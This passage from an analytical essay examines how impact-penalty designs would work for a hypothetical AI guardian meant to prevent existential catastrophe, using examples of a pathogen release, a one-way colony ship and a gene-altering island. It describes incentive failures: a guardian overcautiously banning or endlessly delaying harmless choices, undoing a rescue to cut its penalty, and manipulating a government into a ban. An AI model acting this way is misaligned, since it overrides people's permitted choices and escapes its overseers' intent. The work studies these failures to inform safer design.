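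Lost potential includes what humanity loses by standing still. Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a guardian that froze civilization forever would have caused the kind of catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) goes further and explores the view that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because the future could still fall far short of what is possible. A guardian that accepted either view would have a reason to limit how much it restricts humanity.

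This is a strong reply to a guardian that permanently bans all change, but it works less well against one that keeps postponing change. As with the village bridge, no future is ruled out as long as people might be allowed to build next year. Ord's category covers only unrecoverable dystopias, and a temporary ban never looks unrecoverable while it is in force. Goertzel says that if people still didn't know how to create a superintelligent AI safely when his plan's 200 years ended, one obvious possibility would be to launch the nanny for a couple of hundred more. If they learned how after only 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180. He replies that life would be pretty good in the meantime and that patience is a virtue.

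The guardian could count delay as a loss. In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why waiting might be very harmful, which he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis". People who might otherwise enjoy much longer and better lives are dying of old age, and others suffer in ways that more advanced technology could prevent. Natural disasters could also destroy civilization before it achieves much of what it could.

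But the delay looks like a small loss if the guardian compares it with the whole future. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord said that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humanity roughly 800,000. If the value of the future is proportional to its length, and 200 years under a guardian are worth nothing, the delay loses 200/800,000 of that value, or one part in 4,000. It is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 4,000. Ord also said that the Earth should stay habitable for complex life for at least 500 million years. If humanity lasted that long, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability by more than one in 2.5 million.

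A guardian that made this calculation would take stagnation into account and still accept almost any delay, because two centuries are negligible compared with the length of the future. But people who lived and died during those two centuries would spend their whole lives under the restrictions. The objection succeeds only if the mandate gives those people much more weight than their share of the total.

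### Systems that do not maximize rewards

The agents in the grids chose the actions with the highest calculated value. Present AI systems are more complicated. The best-known ones are language models, which first learn to predict text and then receive further training, some of it with rewards. Those rewards strengthen some kinds of behavior, but the trained system doesn't necessarily plan its actions to collect as much reward as possible. It may follow instructions, imitate people or refuse a plan because it seems drastic.

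Goertzel's nanny would be closer to the agents in the grids. He specifies an explicit set of goals and a mechanism that selects whichever actions the nanny "rationally calculates will best help it achieve those goals". He expects advanced AI to come from designs of this kind, though he acknowledges that a system copied from the human brain might be harder to turn into a nanny. The objection therefore has little force against the design he proposed.

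This objection has more force when the guardian is based on a language model. Such a system might have been trained on a great deal of writing about liberty and paternalism, and it might weigh concerns about them against its mandate without being told to. The grids provide no evidence about how it would do this. However, the wording of its instructions could still lead it to be overprotective. If they required it to prevent any permanent loss of humanity's potential, it could infer that a new technology might cause such a loss and recommend a ban, without any reward for doing so.

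People can behave this way too. If a drug regulator's staff got the blame for every harmful drug they approved but never for a cure they delayed, they would probably approve too few drugs, even though none of them was trying to maximize a score. But they would be unlikely to refuse every drug, because they would have colleagues to argue with, patients writing to them and some sense of when caution had become absurd.

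## Whether the repairs would work for a guardian

Researchers designed the repairs for agents that fetch boxes and rescue vases. Three irreversible acts by people give a sense of how the repairs would work in a guardian. In the first, a laboratory is about to release an engineered pathogen that would kill almost everyone. In the second, ten thousand settlers are about to leave the solar system on a ship that can't turn back, and the guardian can never reach them again. In the third, an island population has voted to alter genes that its children will inherit. The alteration protects against most viruses, but people who have it can't have children with people who don't.

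A guardian should stop the release. Most people would probably want it to let the ship go, and to leave the islanders alone unless the alteration endangered somebody else. The islanders' case is less clear than the ship's, because their children have no vote. The papers on impact penalties don't discuss cases like these, so applying their formulas to a guardian is an extrapolation.

### A world with 160 futures

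An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. Humanity has 160 possible futures, all of them open when the guardian starts work. A new technology, such as the islanders' gene therapy, would leave 130 open. A catastrophe, such as the release of the pathogen, would leave only one, an empty planet. The guardian has no task reward yet, only a penalty equal to β times the share of futures lost.

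| What people do | Futures still open | Loss from the starting state | Loss from the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the technology | 130 | 30/160 = 0.1875 | 0 |
| Cause the catastrophe | 1 | 159/160 ≈ 0.994 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline gives the guardian a reason to resist both the diner's meal and the release of the pathogen. Switching to the inaction baseline removes both reasons, because people would have done the same things without the guardian.

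A guardian with the inaction baseline therefore needs a separate reward for protecting people. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with penalties, reports that agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, settled into useless inaction, and their success at the task fell to zero in every run. But once the guardian has a reward for protecting people, somebody has to specify which events it should prevent.

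The penalty can also work against the reward. A decrease-only penalty doesn't discourage a needless ban on the technology, because the ban leaves more futures open than the baseline does. A penalty on all differences does discourage the ban, but it discourages preventing the catastrophe about five times as strongly (159/160 versus 30/160).

### How heavy the penalty can be

The starting-state baseline might still work if the designer chose the weight β so that only the catastrophe was worth preventing. Suppose the penalty applies once and the guardian loses 1 point for any act of prevention. It prevents the catastrophe if 0.994β is more than 1, so β must be above about 1.01. It blocks the technology if 0.1875β is more than 1, so β must be above about 5.33. With any β between those values, the guardian prevents only the catastrophe.

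This range narrows when a harmless change closes more futures.

| Futures the harmless change leaves open | Loss | Weights that stop only the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.1875 | 1.01 to 5.33 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 1.01 to 2 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.994 | none |

The settlers' ship could belong near the bottom of this table, since its departure rules out every future in which humanity stays in one solar system. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem at a chemical plant, where the penalty depends on the mass of waste, so a reaction that produces a little poison scores better than one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Giving the penalty a high weight shuts the plant down, while a low weight leaves the risk of toxic waste.

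The range shrinks even faster when the catastrophe is uncertain. If it has probability p, the guardian expects to lose only 0.994p by standing aside, so the lower limit rises to about 1.01/p. Below a probability of about 19%, that limit exceeds 5.33, so any weight high enough to prevent the catastrophe also blocks the technology. For the guardian to act on a 1% chance of extinction, β has to be about 101. At that weight it would also block any harmless change that was certain to close two or more of the 160 futures. Real dangers are usually uncertain, so this seems a more serious problem than the narrowing in the table.

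Finding a suitable weight would be risky even if one existed. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI still does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one with the next step. In some cases there may be no safe range.

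If a guardian uses the starting-state baseline, its designer has no safe weight to start with. A very high weight makes the guardian intervene everywhere, because every change that people make adds to its penalty. If the designer starts with a low weight, they may not find out that it is too low until a catastrophe happens.

### The empty baseline after a rescue

Suppose the guardian has the inaction baseline and a reward for protecting people, and that humanity would have died out if the guardian had done nothing. The guardian stops the pathogen, and people later adopt the new technology, which leaves 130 futures open. The penalty compares this world with one that has no people, where only one future is open.

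With a decrease-only penalty, that single future is all the guardian can lose, so the deviation is at most 1/160 whatever the guardian does. It could ground every ship and imprison the islanders and incur almost no penalty. Schimpf and Fluri predicted the same kind of failure for the future-task method.

A penalty on all differences has the opposite fault, because it gives the guardian a lasting reason to undo the rescue. The rescued world has 129 more open futures than the baseline, so the deviation is 129/160, or about 0.81, for as long as humanity survives. If the penalty applies every year and β is 2, the guardian loses about 1.6 points a year. It would lose only 1 point by letting the catastrophe happen after all, so it would gain from doing so within a year.

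The designer could reward the guardian for every year in which humanity is alive, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest for a vase that should stay off the belt. If the yearly reward is more than 0.81β, the guardian no longer gains by undoing the rescue. But every additional open future still adds 1/160 to the deviation, so the guardian does best if humanity is alive and has almost nothing left to choose. With two futures open, the empty planet and one other, it gets the full reward with a deviation of only 1/160.

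This resembles Turner's cured patients in stasis, but the guardian's incentives are stranger than caution. It would gain if the islanders altered their genes, because that would rule out thirty possible futures. It would also gain by banning an invention that made new ones possible.

### Comparing with a world that survived

Armstrong and Levinstein knew that low impact and rescue conflict. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would not help them aim. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which supplies one coordinate. Alice is required to have a low impact only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway because Bob's coordinate is missing, so Alice can supply the right number and still count as low impact. The same is true of Bob, so both supply the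 right numbers and the laser hits the asteroid.

The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on, because its goal then concerns a world that it knows isn't the real one. A guardian that monitored the whole Earth would surely notice the other AI.

Another proposal in the same paper suits a guardian better. In its example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The AI has to keep its impact low given that announcement, so the impact measure compares the results of its actions with worlds where it was off and the owners got rich on random advice.

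For a guardian, the announcement could be that humanity has survived the century. The baseline would then be a world that survived by luck, with perhaps 130 futures open. The rescued world matches this baseline, so the penalty gives the guardian no reason to undo the rescue, and closing another 30 futures adds 30/160 to the deviation.

Armstrong and Levinstein want the announcement to have a reasonable chance of coming true without the AI, so this repair wouldn't cover a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. The worlds that survive by luck may also be unattractive. Suppose that, without a guardian, half of all possible worlds are police states and half are free societies, and that 90% of the police states survive and 10% of the free societies do. Then nine out of ten surviving worlds are police states, and a guardian could impose one without departing far from the baseline.

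Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the single alternative history with probabilities, which they had not seen anyone implement. Suppose the designer fixes these probabilities when the guardian starts work, and the chance of catastrophe without it is 10%. The baseline is then a 90% chance of a living world with 130 open futures. A decrease-only deviation can reach about 0.73 instead of 1/160, so the penalty again discourages the guardian from closing most of humanity's futures. A penalty on all differences would still be a mistake, because it is lowest when the guardian leaves humanity its original 10% chance of extinction.

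### Resetting the baseline after every action

The stepwise inaction baseline also works for the rescue, because the world after the rescue becomes the baseline at the next step. The guardian then has no reason to undo the rescue. If it later closes 30 futures in a single action, the deviation is 30/160.

By itself, this baseline gives the guardian no reason to stop the pathogen, the ship or the gene therapy, since standing aside never adds to the penalty. If the guardian's task gives it some reason to keep the ship at home, the penalty should discourage this, but the guardian can avoid most of it by delaying the launch one year at a time, because in each rollout the ship leaves only a year later.

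With a discount of 0.99 per year, each year's postponement lowers the reachability of any settled future by at most 0.01. After a century of postponements, the settlement that would have existed by then is still a hundred years away. Measured against an inaction baseline that ran from the start, the loss of that future would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Measured against the stepwise baseline, the loss from the latest year's delay would still be at most 0.01.

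Emergency powers raise the problem of the open front door on a larger scale. Suppose the guardian quarantines a continent to contain the pathogen, and a permanent quarantine would close 40 futures. In the rollout the guardian never lifts the quarantine, so the deviation on the first day is 40/160, or 0.25, even if the guardian lifts it later. A penalty on all differences adds another 0.25 for lifting it. The task reward would have to give the guardian a reason to lift the quarantine, and a reward for safety alone may not.

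### Exempting people's choices

Turner's iterative counterfactual exempts people's choices from the penalty. This seems right for the settlers and the islanders, but releasing a pathogen is also a choice, so the exemption removes the guardian's reason to stop that too. *RLVP* recommends a related rule for training, which is to penalize an agent only for what it does. This makes sense for an agent with a separate task, but a guardian can fail by doing nothing, as it does when it lets the pathogen out.

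The exemption is useful after a rescue. The guardian may incur a penalty for stopping the release, but what the survivors do afterward doesn't add to it. But the exemption also permits scapegoating. A guardian that wanted the ship to stay could persuade a government that the engines were unsafe, and the government's ban would count as people's own choice.

A narrower exemption could cover only choices whose main consequences fall on people who agreed to them. The release would not qualify, because its victims never agreed. The adults on the ship agreed to live there, but children born on the way would not have, and the islanders' grandchildren would not have agreed to their genes. Nobody agrees to the circumstances of their own birth, so requiring these children's agreement would let the guardian review almost any decision to have a child, while ignoring them would permit parents to do some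 terrible things. The designer has to decide how to count them before the exemption can separate the cases.

### Counting people's options

An objective that measures people's own options gives the guardian a direct reason to stop the pathogen. The measure has to count the dead as people with no options, since an average over the living would miss most of the loss. If it scores only the options people have now, it won't compare the world after a rescue with a baseline in which the people are gone.

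The ship is a harder case. The settlers give up nearly everything they could do on Earth for life inside one hull, although their descendants may have a planet. Until the launch, they can still choose to stay or go, so the guardian has the same kind of reason to delay them as the helper that kept the diner waiting. The diner can still eat an hour later, but if the launch depends on a rare alignment of the planets, even a short delay amounts to a refusal.

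For the islanders, the answer depends on which goals the measure includes, and so on whether anyone foresaw what altered people would want to do. Suppose the measure starts with 100 goals that each islander could certainly achieve. The alteration rules out 20 of them and makes possible 50 others that unaltered people never thought to list. On the original list, each islander's power falls by about 0.32 bits, because log₂(80/100) ≈ −0.32. If the list included the new goals, it would rise by about 0.38 bits, because log₂(130/100) ≈ 0.38.

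### Learning which futures matter

Suppose the guardian learns from human feedback how much each of the 160 futures matters, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for states. People give a combined weight of 1% to the 30 futures that the technology closes, and no weight to the empty planet. With the starting-state baseline, the loss is then 0.01 for the technology and 1 for the catastrophe. The guardian now stops only the catastrophe for any β between 1 and 100, compared with 1.01 to 5.33 when all futures count equally. With a β between 50 and 100, it would prevent even a catastrophe with a 2% probability and still permit the technology.

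This is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on whose feedback the guardian uses. Ten thousand people want to leave on the ship. If billions of others would rather they stayed, a guardian that averages the weights over everybody may keep them at home. People elsewhere may also find the islanders' plan repugnant. If their feedback gives the 30 closed futures half of the total weight, the upper limit on β falls from 100 to 2.

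Opinions also change once people get used to something. In vitro fertilization alarmed many people in the 1970s and is now ordinary medicine. A guardian that had learned its weights in 1975 and never updated them might have kept resisting it. Updating the weights would help, but people can't get used to a change that the guardian has prevented.

Learned weights don't fix the inaction baseline's problem after a rescue, and they make it worse if the penalty applies to all differences. The 129 futures that the rescue kept open now have a combined weight of 99%, so the deviation rises from 0.81 to 0.99. The guardian's penalty for saving these futures increases with how much people value them. To avoid this, the objective would have to count the survival of good futures as an improvement, and it would then describe what people value instead of only measuring change.

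### Asking first

Lindner and colleagues mention that, instead of directly reducing the system's reward, a high penalty could signal that the designer should give the system feedback. In the example, any loss above 0.1 could make the guardian stop and ask. It would ask about both the technology and the catastrophe, and people could give a different answer for each, so no single weight would have to separate the two cases.

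The ship and the gene therapy take years to prepare, which leaves plenty of time for questions, but the pathogen may leave only an hour. People could approve some interventions in advance, such as stopping the release of a lethal virus, though only for dangers they had thought of.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal, from a blog post by Kosoy, to judge an AI's performance against that of an AI that always delegates to a human. A designer could use the same comparison as an impact baseline. If a human official would have stopped the pathogen when the guardian reported it, humanity survives in the baseline, which removes the problem of the empty world. For the ship, the result depends on whether the guardian delegates to the captain or to a government that wants the passengers back.

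Recent work with language-model agents gives some reason to prefer information to penalties. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favors for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors reduced the rate of harm among favors set as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported downstream errors appeared to help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to carry them out. A guardian could learn in this way from wrongly detaining a ship but not from an extinction, so for the worst cases it would need the right answer beforehand.

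The table gives the behavior that each repair encourages when nothing else in the guardian's objective settles the matter.

| Repair | Pathogen release | Settlers' ship | Islanders' alteration | After a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting-state baseline) | stops it if β is high enough | stops it if β is high enough | stops it if β is high enough | keeps guarding the original futures |
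| Inaction baseline | permits it | permits it | permits it | almost no restraint, or a reason to close futures |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | permits it | permits it, but hardly penalizes repeated delay | permits it | no reason to undo the rescue, or to end emergency measures |
| Exempting people's choices | permits it | permits it, but also permits a ban obtained by persuasion | permits it, with the same loophole | no reason to undo the rescue |
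| Measuring people's options | stops it | delays it | depends on the list of goals | no empty baseline |
| Learned weights with the starting-state baseline | stops it over a wide range of β | depends on whose feedback counts | depends on whose feedback counts, and when | keeps guarding the futures people valued |
| Asking first | stops it if people answer in time or approved it earlier | depends on whom it asks | depends on whom it asks | no reason to undo the rescue if the deviation only prompts a question |
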